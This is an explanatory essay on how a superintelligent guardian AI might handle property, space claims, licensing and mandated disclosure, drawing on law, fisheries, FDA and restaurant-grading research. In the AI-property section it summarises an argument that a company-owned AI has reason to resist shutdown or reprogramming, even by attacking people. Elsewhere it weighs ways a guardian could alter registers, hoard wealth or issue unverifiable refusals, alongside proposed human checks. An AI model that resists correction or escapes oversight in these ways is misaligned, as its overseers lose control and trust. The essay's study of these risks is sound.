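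Under a property rule, Taney may pollute only if he buys Marshall's consent at a price Marshall accepts. They would probably settle between $6,000 and $10,000. If Marshall is so fond of his garden that he wants $15,000, the air stays clean.

Under a liability rule, Taney may pollute without Marshall's permission, as long as he pays what a court thinks the harm is worth. If the court decides on $6,000, Marshall cannot stop the smoke by proving that he would have demanded more.

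Under a rule of inalienability, Marshall may not sell. The air stays clean even if both men would prefer the smoke and the money.

The law could instead give Taney an entitlement to pollute. With these figures, he would burn cheap coal whoever held the entitlement, unless Marshall held it and it was inalienable. But Taney would be $10,000 a year better off if he held the entitlement, and at most $4,000 better off if Marshall did. The choice of first owner can therefore matter a great deal to the people involved even when it doesn't change the amount of smoke.

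Property rules work badly when many people have to agree. Calabresi and Melamed imagine a town of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 for a park, on land divided among 1,000 owners who value their plots at $8,000 each. The park is worth $10 million and the land $8 million, but if enough owners hold out for a share of the difference, the price rises above $10 million and nobody gets a park. Compulsory purchase, a liability rule, solves this, but officials can't distinguish a greedy owner from one who is sentimentally attached to the land. The difficulty of knowing what something is worth to its owner is also one reason to punish thieves instead of charging them the value of what they took, since otherwise anybody could buy anything without the owner's consent.

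A superintelligent guardian might estimate each owner's true price quite accurately. This would remove much of the efficiency argument for asking owners before transferring their property. The guardian could transfer houses and farms to whoever valued them most and compensate every loser in full, but nobody would own a home in the ordinary sense, because they couldn't refuse an offer for it. People who want to keep that veto would have to write it into the guardian's mandate for its own sake.

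### Enforcing holdings and creating them

To stop one country from seizing another's oilfield, a guardian needs to know who held the field before and whether they agreed to give it up. This takes some judgement, because many holdings began with conquest and some borders are still in dispute, but the guardian can start from current borders.

When nobody owns something, somebody has to decide who gets a share, how large it is, when they get it and whether they may sell it. Calabresi and Melamed group the possible reasons for such decisions under economic efficiency, the distribution of wealth and other considerations of justice, and these often conflict.

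Even an equal division requires choices that people could dispute. Yudkowsky's Sysop would have given each living person a six-billionth of the Solar System, which was roughly an equal share in 2001. The world now has more than 8 billion people, and anyone born the day after the division would depend on somebody else's generosity. A later date would favour countries with high birth rates over countries with old populations. Dividing space among governments, or among those able to reach it, would favour quite different groups.

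Calabresi and Melamed point out that without a decision about entitlements, "might makes right", and the stronger or shrewder party gets the goods. A guardian that refused to decide who owns what in space would probably hand it to whoever launched first.

### Claims to space

*A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes an imaginary case in which England buys the Milky Way in 1700. The paper argues that the purchase is defective because the powers of 1700 did not speak for people alive today and didn't understand how much they were giving up. The night watchman would block such a claim today for the same reasons.

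These reasons closely match two of Calabresi and Melamed's grounds for inalienability. A sale may harm third parties, including future generations who can't reverse it, and sellers may be badly placed to judge their own interests. The night watchman would in effect make galaxies inalienable for a time.

People may soon know much more about what space is worth, which is a good reason to wait before claiming it. But if failing to represent later generations were enough to invalidate a claim, nobody could ever claim anything, because no generation speaks for all later ones. Any date for "unlocking" part of space would therefore need a justification other than representation.

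Calabresi and Melamed also warn that a ban on sales always makes some group richer, and that this may be the ban's real purpose. Suppose a poor country wants to sell its future share of the galaxy to pay for hospitals. The ban preserves the share for later generations, but present citizens go without the hospitals. Countries that expect to be more powerful in 50 years gain from the delay.

International law already has a version of the ban. The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States* (1967), known as the Outer Space Treaty, forbids countries to appropriate the Moon or any other part of space by claiming sovereignty, use, occupation or any other means. President Trump's declaration that "the Moon is ours", which appears in Open Magazine's *From ‘The Moon is ours’ to ‘Hormuz is American territory’* (2026), therefore gave the United States no legal title to it. The treaty also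 lets every country explore and use space freely, makes governments responsible for what their companies do there, and provides that a rover or a base still belongs to whoever owned it before launch.

The 1967 treaty that governs the Moon doesn't say who owns ice that a company has dug out of it. According to Pavlova and Klyuchnikova, in *International Legal and National Aspects of Regulation of Space Resource Extraction Activities*, the United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan give companies ownership of what they extract, without formally challenging the ban on appropriation. A United Nations working group has considered a clause stating that extraction doesn't inherently amount to national appropriation. Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025) notes that countries had reached no common understanding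 on the clause by October 2025. The group published a consolidated draft of its principles in September 2026 and has planned six meetings before its parent body's session in April 2027. Ünüvar's *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* (2026) describes the negotiations. The principles will not be binding. The Artemis Accords, which set out practical rules for lunar missions and have 70 signatories, aren't binding either. The 1967 treaty set up no court or police force, according to Space Daily's *The treaty that governs the Moon was written in 1967* (2026). Any country can leave the treaty on a year's notice.

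The Outer Space Treaty has no body to enforce it. A guardian could do so, but it would then have to resolve the treaty's ambiguities. Suppose Singapore's probes surround a distant star with solar panels. Singapore might call this free use, while its rivals might call it appropriation by occupation. The text offers support for both readings, and the guardian's interpretation would determine who got the star.

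Pultarova (2026) reports in *Don't turn the moon into the Wild West, scientists warn* that some researchers have called for a moratorium on industrial exploitation of the Moon because they fear irreversible damage to it. Such a moratorium doesn't require a theory of who should eventually own the Moon, so it would give a guardian less discretion than an unlocking scheme would.

### What replaces war as the last resort

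The commenter who objected that banning war changes every negotiation was concerned with each side's BATNA ("best alternative to a negotiated agreement"), which is what that side gets if talks fail.

Suppose the United States and China are dividing 100 star systems. Both expect that a war would destroy 40 of them and leave the United States with 40 and China with 20. Assume that in a bargain each side gets its fallback plus half of whatever remains. The table compares war with two rules that a guardian might enforce instead.

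| If talks fail | US fallback | Chinese fallback | Bargain (US–China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War | 40 | 20 | 60–40 |
| Nobody may claim anything | 0 | 0 | 50–50 |
| Whoever arrives first keeps it, and American probes are faster | 80 | 20 | 80–20 |

The United States would lose 10 systems if the guardian blocked all claims until the two sides agreed, and China would lose 20 if the guardian enforced first come, first served. So each has a reason to reject a guardian that the other would accept. The commenter thought a compromise might still be possible if the gains from agreement were large enough.

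The treaty's drafters could copy the fallbacks that war would have produced, which would fit the post's idea of a bargain proportional to each power's strength. This might keep the strongest countries' support, but it would continue to reward them for their armies after the guardian had made those armies useless. Even if the night watchman never signed the final deal, the fallback it enforces would largely determine the terms, which weakens the post's claim that it "doesn't decide how to allocate the universe".

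### Fishing quotas

Allocating resources first come, first served has a poor record on Earth. *Resource extraction in outer space* suggests a parallel between asteroid mining and the right of capture, the old rule that makes a wild animal the property of whoever catches it. When a government limits only the total catch of a fish species, this rule encourages every crew to race for a share. By the early 1990s, Alaska's halibut season had shrunk to two or three days a year in the main fishing areas.

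Catch shares give each fisherman, company or community a percentage of the total catch, usually with the right to trade it. After Alaska introduced them for halibut in 1995, the season lasted about eight months. Holders also have a reason to protect the fish stock, because their shares gain value as it recovers.

Costello, Gaines and Lynham tested this in *Can Catch Shares Prevent Fisheries Collapse?* (2008), using records from 11,135 fisheries between 1950 and 2003. By the end of that period, 121 of them had adopted catch shares. They counted a fishery as collapsed if its catch fell below 10 per cent of its historical maximum. About 27 per cent of the world's fisheries had collapsed by 2003, but the rate among those with catch shares was about half that of the others.

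Governments might have chosen healthier fisheries for the reform, so the researchers also compared each fishery that had catch shares with similar ones in the same ecosystem or for related species. Collapse was still about 7 percentage points less common with catch shares. Each further year under the system lowered the rate by about half a point, roughly enough to cancel the worldwide trend. The researchers estimated that only 9 per cent of fisheries would have collapsed by 2003 if all had switched in 1970. They cautioned that the results were not a blanket endorsement of catch shares, and that catches are a poorer measure of collapse than the number of fish in the sea.

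Later work suggests that much of the benefit came from the limit on the total catch. In a 2012 article, Michael Melnychuk and colleagues compared 345 fish stocks. Overfishing affected 41 per cent of the stocks where governments restricted only fishing effort, such as days at sea, 13 per cent of those with a limit on the total catch, and 9 per cent of those that also had catch shares. They found no evidence that either catch limits or catch shares had increased the quantity of fish. A guardian protecting a resource might therefore get most of the benefit from a ban on taking more than a fixed total, without deciding who owns the resource.

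Tradable shares also tend to end up with a few owners. Unearthed, Greenpeace's journalism unit, found in 2018 that five families on the *Sunday Times* Rich List owned or controlled 29 per cent of Britain's fishing quota. Terra Daily's *New Study Offers Solution To Global Fisheries Collapse* (2008) reports that limits on how much one owner may hold, and community-owned quotas, have helped some ports survive. A guardian that issued tradable permits for computing power would need similar limits.

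### Commons without an outside enforcer

The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed in *Governing the Commons* (1990) that people can sometimes manage a shared resource without private owners or an outside enforcer. At Alanya in Turkey, about 100 fishermen used to fight over the best places to set their nets. After a decade of trial and error, they agreed on a list of sites. Each September they drew lots for a starting place, and every day each boat moved to the next site, so everyone had a turn at the best ones. A fisherman who found somebody else at his good spot had a strong reason to object, so the system needed no inspectors.

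Ostrom found that lasting arrangements usually had clear boundaries, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. Governments also left the users free to organise. But each of her cases involved 50 to 15,000 people in a single country, and she also describes fisheries that failed.

She also used a game to show how accurate an outside enforcer must be. Two herders earn 10 each if both limit their grazing and nothing if both overgraze. If only one overgrazes, he earns 11 and the other loses 1. A fine of 2 for overgrazing makes limiting the better choice if the enforcer never errs. But suppose the enforcer wrongly fines 30 per cent of those who limit their grazing and misses 30 per cent of those who overgraze. A herder whose neighbour limits his grazing then earns an average of 9.4 by doing the same and 9.6 by overgrazing. The enforcer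 has to be right more than 75 per cent of the time for limiting to be the better choice.

A superintelligent guardian would presumably be well informed, so Ostrom's point about badly informed officials is a weak objection to it. Her evidence that users write good rules for themselves is more relevant. A guardian could leave the fishers of Alanya alone and intervene only when a shared resource was close to collapse. Space is less promising for self-government, because the users don't know one another and someone who settles a distant star may never have to deal with the neighbours.

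### Property for AI systems

In a guardian's world, other AIs might also own property. Salib and Goldstein, in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, argue that letting human-level AIs hold property, make contracts and sue for damage would reduce the risk of catastrophic conflict with people. Under present law an AI belongs to a company, which has a strong incentive to shut it down or reprogram it if its goals differ even partly from the company's. This gives the AI a reason to resist, which in turn gives people a reason to act sooner. Salib and Goldstein describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace.

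A right not to be shut down wouldn't solve this, they argue, because people couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs improved, and it would benefit the AI only at people's expense. A single contract for peace wouldn't work either, since after a breach there would be nobody left to sue. But a court could enforce small trades, such as computing power in return for a cure for a disease. The AI would also need property rights, because it would have no reason to trade if it couldn't keep what it earned.

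Suppose an attack would bring an AI a single gain of 100, while trade brings it 10 a year. After ten years, trade has brought as much as the attack would have, and the gains continue. But if people have so little to offer that trade brings only 1 a year, matching the attack would take a century. Salib and Goldstein reply that people could remain useful even if AIs did every job better, because an AI's time might be too valuable to spend on simpler work. This shows that trade could continue, but not that it would be worth more to the AI than the land and energy people use. Salib and Goldstein accept that these rights are not a complete solution.

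A guardian could punish whichever side broke a peace agreement, so peace between people and weaker AIs would depend less on trade. This would offer little protection against the guardian itself, which could take what it wanted without fear of a court. The night-watchman role would allow the guardian to earn money ethically in the world economy to pay for its own improvement. It would be so much better at trading than its competitors that it could grow enormously rich without cheating anyone, and it would then be enforcing its own property rights. Its mandate could cap its holdings, as some fisheries cap each owner's quota.

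### Registers and lock-in

Existing ownership is fairly easy to check. If a guardian evicts a mining company from a site, anyone can look up who held the site. Open Lunar Foundation's *Lunar Ledger* (2026) describes a proposed international platform for sharing information about objects and activities on the Moon, and the Outer Space Treaty already lets countries visit one another's lunar bases on a reciprocal basis. People would need to keep their own copies of any such register, because a guardian that controlled the only copy could alter it.

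People who agree on every entry in the register can still disagree about whether the first allocation was fair, such as whether the United States should have 60 stars or 50. A procedure is easier to check than an outcome, and the fishermen at Alanya could all watch the draw. But somebody would still have to decide who could enter a lottery for galaxies and how many tickets each entrant would get.

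A mistake at this stage is also very hard to correct. In the 1980s Iceland gave free fishing quotas to people who had fished in the previous few years, and it later let them sell the quotas. Two fishermen without enough quota went fishing anyway, and after the courts fined them they complained to the UN Human Rights Committee. In 2007 the committee found that turning the original grants into permanent privileges was discriminatory. By then many holders had bought their quotas at full price, so taking them back would have hurt people who had received nothing free. Iceland made some changes but kept the basic system.

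Iceland's parliament could at least have abolished the quotas. A guardian that enforced ownership against everyone, including legislatures, would remove that possibility, so lock-in is the main overreach to fear from a property regime. Lock-in could happen even if the guardian never took anything from anyone. Leases that expire after, say, 30 years would leave later generations some choice, though they would weaken the holder's reason to look after the resource. Their expiry would also be hard to enforce once people had settled, since the guardian might have to evict families who had never lived anywhere else.

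## Licensing

A government can revoke a licence or let it expire far more easily than it can take back property that somebody has paid for. Licensing also stops fewer harmless acts than a ban does, because people who can show that their plans are safe may go ahead. But somebody has to decide each case, and a guardian that issued licences would decide for the whole world.

### Seven steps to a new medicine

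Medicines have one of the most closely studied licensing systems. In the United States it works like this:

1. The law starts with a general prohibition. Under the U.S. Code's *New drugs* section, nobody may market a new drug unless an approval for it is in effect.
2. A company applies to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).
3. The company submits its evidence, including full reports of studies on whether the drug is safe and whether it works.
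4. The FDA approves the drug or refuses.
5. An approval usually carries conditions, such as a warning on the label or a duty to run another trial.
6. The company reports side effects, and inspectors visit its factories.
7. If the drug proves dangerous or useless, the FDA can withdraw its approval.

The last step can take years. The FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature births, in 2011. The drug didn't work in a large trial reported in 2019, and the FDA withdrew its approval in 2023.

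Companies did not always have the burden of proof. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Drug Approval Process* explains that a 1906 law banned mislabelled and adulterated medicines but didn't require companies to prove that their drugs were safe. In 1937 a medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people, and the next year Congress began to require evidence of safety before sale. Even then, an application took effect after 60 days unless the FDA objected.

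That rule nearly led to disaster in 1960, when a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, thought the safety evidence was weak and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the clock each time. The drug's German maker withdrew it late in 1961. By then it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, nearly all of them outside the United States. In 1962 Congress required the FDA's explicit approval, so a company can no longer sell a new drug just because the agency hasn't responded in time.

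The burden of proof matters most when evidence is scarce. Suppose laboratories propose 100 experiments, and the evidence shows that 30 are safe and 10 are dangerous but leaves the other 60 unclear. If the guardian has to prove danger, 90 experiments go ahead. If the applicants have to prove safety, only 30 do. If silence counts as refusal, the guardian can block all 100 by not responding to the applications.

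Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) proposes something close to a licence for settling other stars. No probe could leave the solar system unless it carried an ASI, which would monitor the new colony and prevent a short list of acts, such as seizing other people's resources or endangering the whole universe. The ASI would let further probes leave the colony only if they carried a copy of it. It has to travel with the probe because news of a violation could take millions of years to reach Earth, so revoking a licence from there would be useless.

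Forethought acknowledges that a bug shared by all the copies would endanger every colony, and that using many different designs makes it more likely that at least one is faulty. If each of a thousand designs independently has a one in a thousand chance of a serious flaw, there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one has such a flaw. Forethought would probably oppose the scheme without strong guarantees that the ASIs would enforce only their narrow list.

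### Mistakes that nobody sees

When a regulator approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify the victims and newspapers can print their photographs. People also die when it refuses a useful drug, but their families don't know that the drug would have saved them. Officials therefore hear much more about their bad approvals than about their bad refusals, which gives them a reason to be too cautious. President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but an official who approves a good drug a year early is unlikely to get one, even though the early approval may save as many lives.

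Comparing countries sometimes reveals that a refusal was a mistake. In the early 1970s the pharmacologist William Wardell compared the United States with Britain and found that British patients had received many useful new drugs years earlier. Comparison can also show that a refusal was right, as when Americans learned how dangerous thalidomide was from countries that had allowed it. If a guardian made licensing decisions for the whole world, there would be no differing national decisions to compare.

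### How strict should a drug trial be?

A useless drug can look effective in a trial by luck. The FDA conventionally accepts no more than a 2.5 per cent chance of this, whatever the disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015) calculated what the limit should be if the regulator weighed the harm to patients from approving useless drugs against the harm from rejecting effective ones.

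They scored the severity of each disease between 0 and 1, using American data on deaths and disability. Pancreatic cancer scored 0.71, and prostate cancer, which doctors can often treat, scored 0.05. They put the harm from taking a useless drug at 0.07, based on figures for the side effects of medical treatment in general. They assumed that a new drug had an even chance of working. They also counted harm during the trial itself, when some patients take a useless drug or everyone else waits for a good one. They found the trial size and approval threshold that would minimise total expected harm.

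For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is

λ = *d*/2 − ln(*r*)/*d*.

Here *d* is the gap between the average result of a working drug and that of a useless one, measured in standard errors, so a bigger trial has a larger *d*. The ratio *r* is the harm of refusing a working drug divided by the harm of approving a useless one. The regulator approves a drug if its result is above the threshold λ. If the two mistakes are equally bad, ln(*r*) is zero and the threshold lies halfway between the two averages. For pancreatic cancer *r* is about 10, which lowers the threshold, so the regulator approves more useless drugs.

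| Disease | Severity | Best chance of approving a useless drug |
|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 0.27 | 8.1% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% |

The conventional 2.5 per cent threshold is therefore much too strict for the deadliest diseases and somewhat too lax for milder ones. The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives thresholds of 23.9 to 27.8 per cent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 per cent for prostate cancer. The FDA's draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), describes minimising expected loss as one possible approach, though 2.5 per cent remains the norm for conventional trials.

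The pattern is more trustworthy than the exact figures. If a drug for pancreatic cancer has a 60 per cent chance of working instead of 50, the best error rate rises from 27.9 to 51.2 per cent. The analysis also takes the quality of new drugs as given, although a lax threshold might attract worse ones. *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023) models companies that know more about their drugs than the regulator does, and puts the cost of the final trials at $50 million. If approval is worth $1 billion, a company that knows its drug is useless can expect to gain $25 million from a trial with a 2.5 per cent error rate, so it won't run one. With an error rate of 27.9 per cent it can expect $279 million, which makes the trial worth running. Fear of lawsuits would deter some companies, and *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) extends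 this kind of model to allow for companies' attitudes to risk. Neither trial costs nor lawsuits would deter a terrorist who applied for a licence to grow a virus.

The formula also suggests how much a guardian's licensing would depend on good evidence. Here a safe experiment corresponds to a working drug and a catastrophic one to a useless drug, again with even starting odds, and the catastrophe is assumed to be ten billion times as bad as refusing a safe experiment. If *d* is 4, slightly less than in the best trial for prostate cancer, the guardian would approve fewer than 1 in 10,000 safe experiments, which would amount to a ban. If *d* is 10, it would approve more than 99 per cent of them. A guardian with excellent evidence could therefore license work that a human regulator would have to forbid. More favourable starting odds would also let it approve more safe experiments, but somebody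 has to choose those odds.

### Car dealers and midwives

Governments license people as well as products. Fellmeth (1985), in *A Theory of Regulation*, calls this a "prior restraint", because it stops people before they have done anything wrong. His example is Paul Rusnak, who wanted to open a BMW dealership in Thousand Oaks, California. Rusnak had BMW's permission and was ready to follow the many rules on selling cars. But California's New Motor Vehicle Board could block a new dealership if a competitor complained, and it blocked his. A dealers' trade association had set up the board, and dealers held three of its seven seats.

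Later studies measured how much licensing restricts entry. In a 2019 article, Peter Blair and Bobby Chung compared American workers on either side of state borders and found that licensing an occupation reduced the number of people in it by 17 to 27 per cent on average.

The evidence on whether licensing improves quality is mixed. Chiara Farronato and colleagues studied an online platform for home services and found that where licensing was stricter, prices were higher but customers were no more satisfied. Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas estimated that customers' greater willingness to pay for licensed work offset about 80 per cent of the increase in price, which suggests some improvement in quality, but not enough to justify the cost. But Mark Anderson and colleagues found that maternal deaths fell by about 7 per cent when American states and cities began to license midwives in the early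 twentieth century.

The case for licensing seems strongest when a mistake can kill and the customer can't judge the work beforehand. Both are true of laboratories that handle dangerous viruses, so the poor results of licensing home repairs are only weak evidence against licensing these laboratories. The bigger worry is that licensing might keep expanding. By 1985 California had more than 60 regulatory agencies, and Fellmeth complains that existing agencies had expanded well beyond any defensible original purpose.

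Fellmeth describes two systems that are less restrictive than licensing. Under a permit system, anyone who registers may practise, and the regulator can later remove people who break the rules. Under certification, anyone may practise, but only people who have proved their competence may use a particular title. Permits would suit activities in which people can survive the first mistake. Certification helps customers choose a competent builder, but it doesn't stop a terrorist from working without the title.

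### What a superintelligent licensor would change

A guardian would probably end licensing delays. Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* that the FDA is still recovering from a mass departure of staff in 2025 and that the shortage is affecting drug companies. A guardian could run more copies of itself and answer most applications in minutes.

A guardian would also know more than human officials. Applicants usually have the burden of proof because a company understands its product better than any official does and can test it more easily. A guardian might understand the product better than the company, so it could reasonably do much of the proving itself, and people would have less reason to let an unanswered application count as refused.

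Capture, in which an industry comes to control its own regulator, should also be less of a problem. Carrigan and Harrington warn that discretion exposes regulators to pressure from interest groups, but a guardian wouldn't need campaign donations or hope for a job with a car dealer. The pressure would shift to the people who write its criteria, so a powerful country could still demand rules that its own laboratories already met. The guardian would also have its own interests at stake when it licensed rival AI systems, rather like the dealers on the California board.

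Licensing would still leave a guardian with discretion. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders announced that they would normally require one main trial of a new drug, plus confirmatory evidence, instead of two trials. A useless drug has a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two trials at the 2.5 per cent level, and a 1 in 40 chance of passing one. The practical change is smaller, because more than half of approvals already relied on one trial and supporting evidence, according to Robert Califf, a former head of the agency. But Congress hadn't changed the law. The officials announced the new standard in a short journal article and reserved the right to demand more trials when they thought fit. *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026) quotes another former official, Peter Pitts, who complained that nobody knew what evidence or consultation lay behind the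 decision. If officials can change a standard this much without new legislation, so could a guardian. Pitts knew enough about drug trials to criticise the officials, but people might not know enough to criticise a superintelligent guardian.

Licensing would give a guardian more power over applicants than a ban would, because it could offer permission in exchange for concessions. Fellmeth notes that the ability to deny or revoke licences also gives a regulator power to make rules. A guardian might let a university keep its DNA machines on condition that the guardian could read the staff's email. The university could hardly refuse if it also needed permission for its computers and its chemistry department. It might even keep quiet about the guardian's mistakes without being threatened. Paul Rusnak could have opened a dealership in another state, but nobody could leave a worldwide guardian's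 territory.

Refusals would also become harder to evaluate. An applicant who disagrees with the FDA can ask other statisticians to reanalyse the trial. But a guardian might refuse an experiment because of its simulation of how a virus would spread, which no human could follow. Relying more on such predictions might make its decisions more accurate, but people would be less able to judge whether a particular refusal was right.

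### Checking the licensor

The simplest remedy is to publish the criteria in advance. A mandate could entitle any laboratory to a licence if it has sealed rooms, trained staff and no listed viruses. If the guardian refused a laboratory that met these criteria, an ordinary inspector could prove that the refusal broke the rules. Precise criteria aren't necessarily sensible, however, and a terrorist might meet them too. The guardian would therefore need some freedom to refuse applicants who met the criteria. A mandate could limit these refusals to, say, 1 per cent of applications, and outsiders could count them.

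Another remedy is approval by default after a deadline, which the FDA already uses for trials on human volunteers. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug* (2011), a company may begin 30 days after the FDA receives its plans unless the agency orders a hold. Some commenters on the rules wanted companies to talk with the reviewer before a hold took effect, and one wanted most holds to wait until every appeal had failed. FDA's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* defends the procedures as suited to a process that gives reviewers little time.

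A deadline lets people verify that the guardian has answered, and it turns silent refusals into open ones that they can count and challenge. It doesn't show that any answer was right, since a guardian could meet every deadline by refusing everybody. Automatic approval after a missed deadline is also risky for the most dangerous work. If somebody disabled the guardian for a month, every pending application to grow smallpox would succeed. For such work, a missed deadline could instead send the case to a human panel.

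A human appeal panel can check facts and procedure. It can establish that a laboratory has the right air filters or that the guardian mistook it for another laboratory. For an appeal to help, the panel has to be able to order the guardian to grant a licence. The panel also has to consist of actual people, because a guardian that simulated the panel's verdict would be judging its own decision.

Appeals are weakest when a refusal rests on a prediction. If a superintelligence gave an experiment a one in a thousand chance of killing everyone, a judge might suspect that the figure was far too high and still uphold the refusal. Michigan's fraud investigators often failed to correct even a much cruder computer system.

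Random approval is the only one of these remedies that measures whether refusals are mistaken. Some lenders have used it, lending to a few people they would normally turn down to learn how many repay. Suppose a guardian refuses 10,000 applications a year for work with mild cold viruses because it gives each a 10 per cent chance of infecting a member of staff. A public lottery grants 200 of them anyway. If the guardian is right, about 20 of the 200 should lead to an infection. If only two do, it has greatly exaggerated the danger, because with a true risk of 10 per cent, two or fewer infections would happen in only about two of every ten million such lotteries.

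People would have to run the lottery and record the accidents themselves. Otherwise the guardian could enter only its most doubtful applicants, or secretly make their laboratories safer or more dangerous. People would also need to decide which work was mild enough to include, without relying entirely on the guardian's opinion.

This method fails for catastrophic hazards. If a guardian says that an experiment has a one in a million chance of starting a plague that kills everyone, testing that figure would again take about 3 million experiments, which would have a 95 per cent chance of causing the plague if the figure was correct. A small lottery of 200 experiments wouldn't help either, because it would almost certainly cause no plague whether the guardian was right or had exaggerated the risk a thousandfold.

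A safer test is to approve a random sample of the refused laboratories for work with a harmless, genetically marked microbe, and then look for it outside. This could show that the guardian had overestimated how often laboratories leak, but not whether the virus they originally wanted to study would kill anyone if it escaped.

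## Mandated disclosure

Under mandated disclosure, a laboratory has to describe its plans, as it would when applying for a licence, but it doesn't have to wait for an answer. This seems to be one of the gentlest requirements a guardian could impose, because nobody has to stop what they are doing.

Mandated disclosure could involve a guardian in three ways. People could have a duty to tell the guardian something, such as which viruses a laboratory keeps in its freezers. The guardian could order people to inform one another, for instance by making the laboratory post that list on its gate. Or the guardian could have a duty to tell people something, such as why it closed the laboratory. Giving the guardian the list increases its power over the laboratory, and posting the list also helps burglars. The guardian's explanation of the closure may be the only evidence people have that it stayed within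 its mandate, so a false explanation could hide almost any breach.

### How disclosure changes conduct

Restaurant managers know how clean their kitchens are, but customers mostly don't. Jin and Leslie explain in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that this leaves a restaurant with little to gain from good hygiene. If every restaurant has to display a hygiene grade, customers can avoid the dirty ones, and an owner may decide that cleaning costs less than losing customers.

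Mandated disclosure can work even if only some customers pay attention to it. *A Framework for Evaluating Consumer Information Regulation* (Mazis, Staelin and colleagues, 1980) reports that manufacturers took salt and artificial ingredients out of baby food because a minority of shoppers read the labels. The change also benefited babies whose parents never read them.

In theory, the law may not need to compel disclosure. Suppose three restaurants score 90, 80 and 70, and customers know the scores but not which restaurant has which. If nobody posts a score, customers expect 80 everywhere, so the best restaurant gains by posting its 90. Customers then expect 75 from the other two, so the second restaurant posts its 80, and customers can infer that the last one scored 70. Economists call this unravelling, and it could also happen to privacy. If a guardian invited people to let it search their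 homes and most agreed, anyone who refused would look suspicious, and the guardian would learn nearly as much as it would from a compulsory search.

People can't protect themselves from a plague by choosing a different laboratory, so a guardian would have to rely on other kinds of pressure. Carrigan and Harrington mention bad publicity, falling share prices and the fear of stricter rules. Managers may also learn something about their own factories while collecting the data. All of this works only on people with something to lose, so it wouldn't make a bioterrorist disclose anything.

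### Restaurant grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Within a month the county voted to make restaurants display their hygiene inspection results as a letter grade in the window, and the rule took effect in January 1998. The county already inspected restaurants before the rule, so Jin and Leslie could study what happened when customers saw the results.

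Jin and Leslie followed 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. The grades raised inspection scores by about 5 per cent. Before grading, a restaurant's revenue had not depended on its score, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned about 5 per cent more than those with a B. The scores might have risen only because inspectors had become more generous, so Jin and Leslie also compared hospital admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles with those in the rest of California, and with admissions for other digestive disorders. Admissions for food-related illness in Los Angeles fell by 20 per cent.

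Nearly 30 places around the world later adopted restaurant grades, and officials or commentators cited this last result in 61 per cent of the local debates that Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader identified for *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The researchers had planned to use hospital admissions in their own Seattle trial of grades, but began to doubt the earlier result when they saw how much such figures vary by chance. They therefore collected hospital records for 1983 to 2009 and reports of salmonella going back to 1964.

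The longer records showed that southern California had suffered the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history just before the original study's hospital data began. Infections were already falling when the grades arrived, and they fell just as fast in neighbouring Orange County, which had no grades:

| Year | Salmonella cases per 100,000, Los Angeles County | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
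| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues applied the original method to the other southern counties, none of which had changed its policy, and found the same apparent effect there.

In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) accepted that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the decline in the rest of southern California. They suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) answered in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* that the region covers ten counties and 55,000 square miles. The apparent benefit also showed up across the region within three months, before inspectors could have graded most of the restaurants in Los Angeles. The decline is far more likely to have come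 from changes in egg production, which farmers had meanwhile reformed after investigators traced much of the outbreak to a single large egg ranch.

Ho and colleagues did not challenge the findings on scores and revenue. But the hospital figures were Jin and Leslie's main evidence that kitchens had become cleaner. Without them, generous inspectors could again explain the higher scores, and the Transparency Policy Project mentions some evidence that inspectors did become more lenient. The study is therefore good evidence that customers respond to a simple grade, but much weaker evidence that the grade made anyone safer. A guardian that published safety grades for laboratories could likewise see the grades improve while the risk of a leak stayed the same.

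### Toxic chemicals and tap water

The Toxics Release Inventory is closer to the problem a guardian faces, because the people a factory poisons are often not its customers. Since the 1980s, American facilities that use large enough quantities of certain chemicals have had to report how much they release, and anyone can look up the figures. Reported releases then fell considerably.

Carrigan and Harrington explain why nobody can say how much of the fall the inventory caused. The Clean Air Act of 1990 tightened the ordinary rules on pollution during the same period. Some companies misreported their releases. Others cut their use of a chemical to just below the reporting threshold and no longer had to report it. If a plant that releases five tons a year does this, the inventory shows a reduction of five tons even if the plant still releases 4.9.

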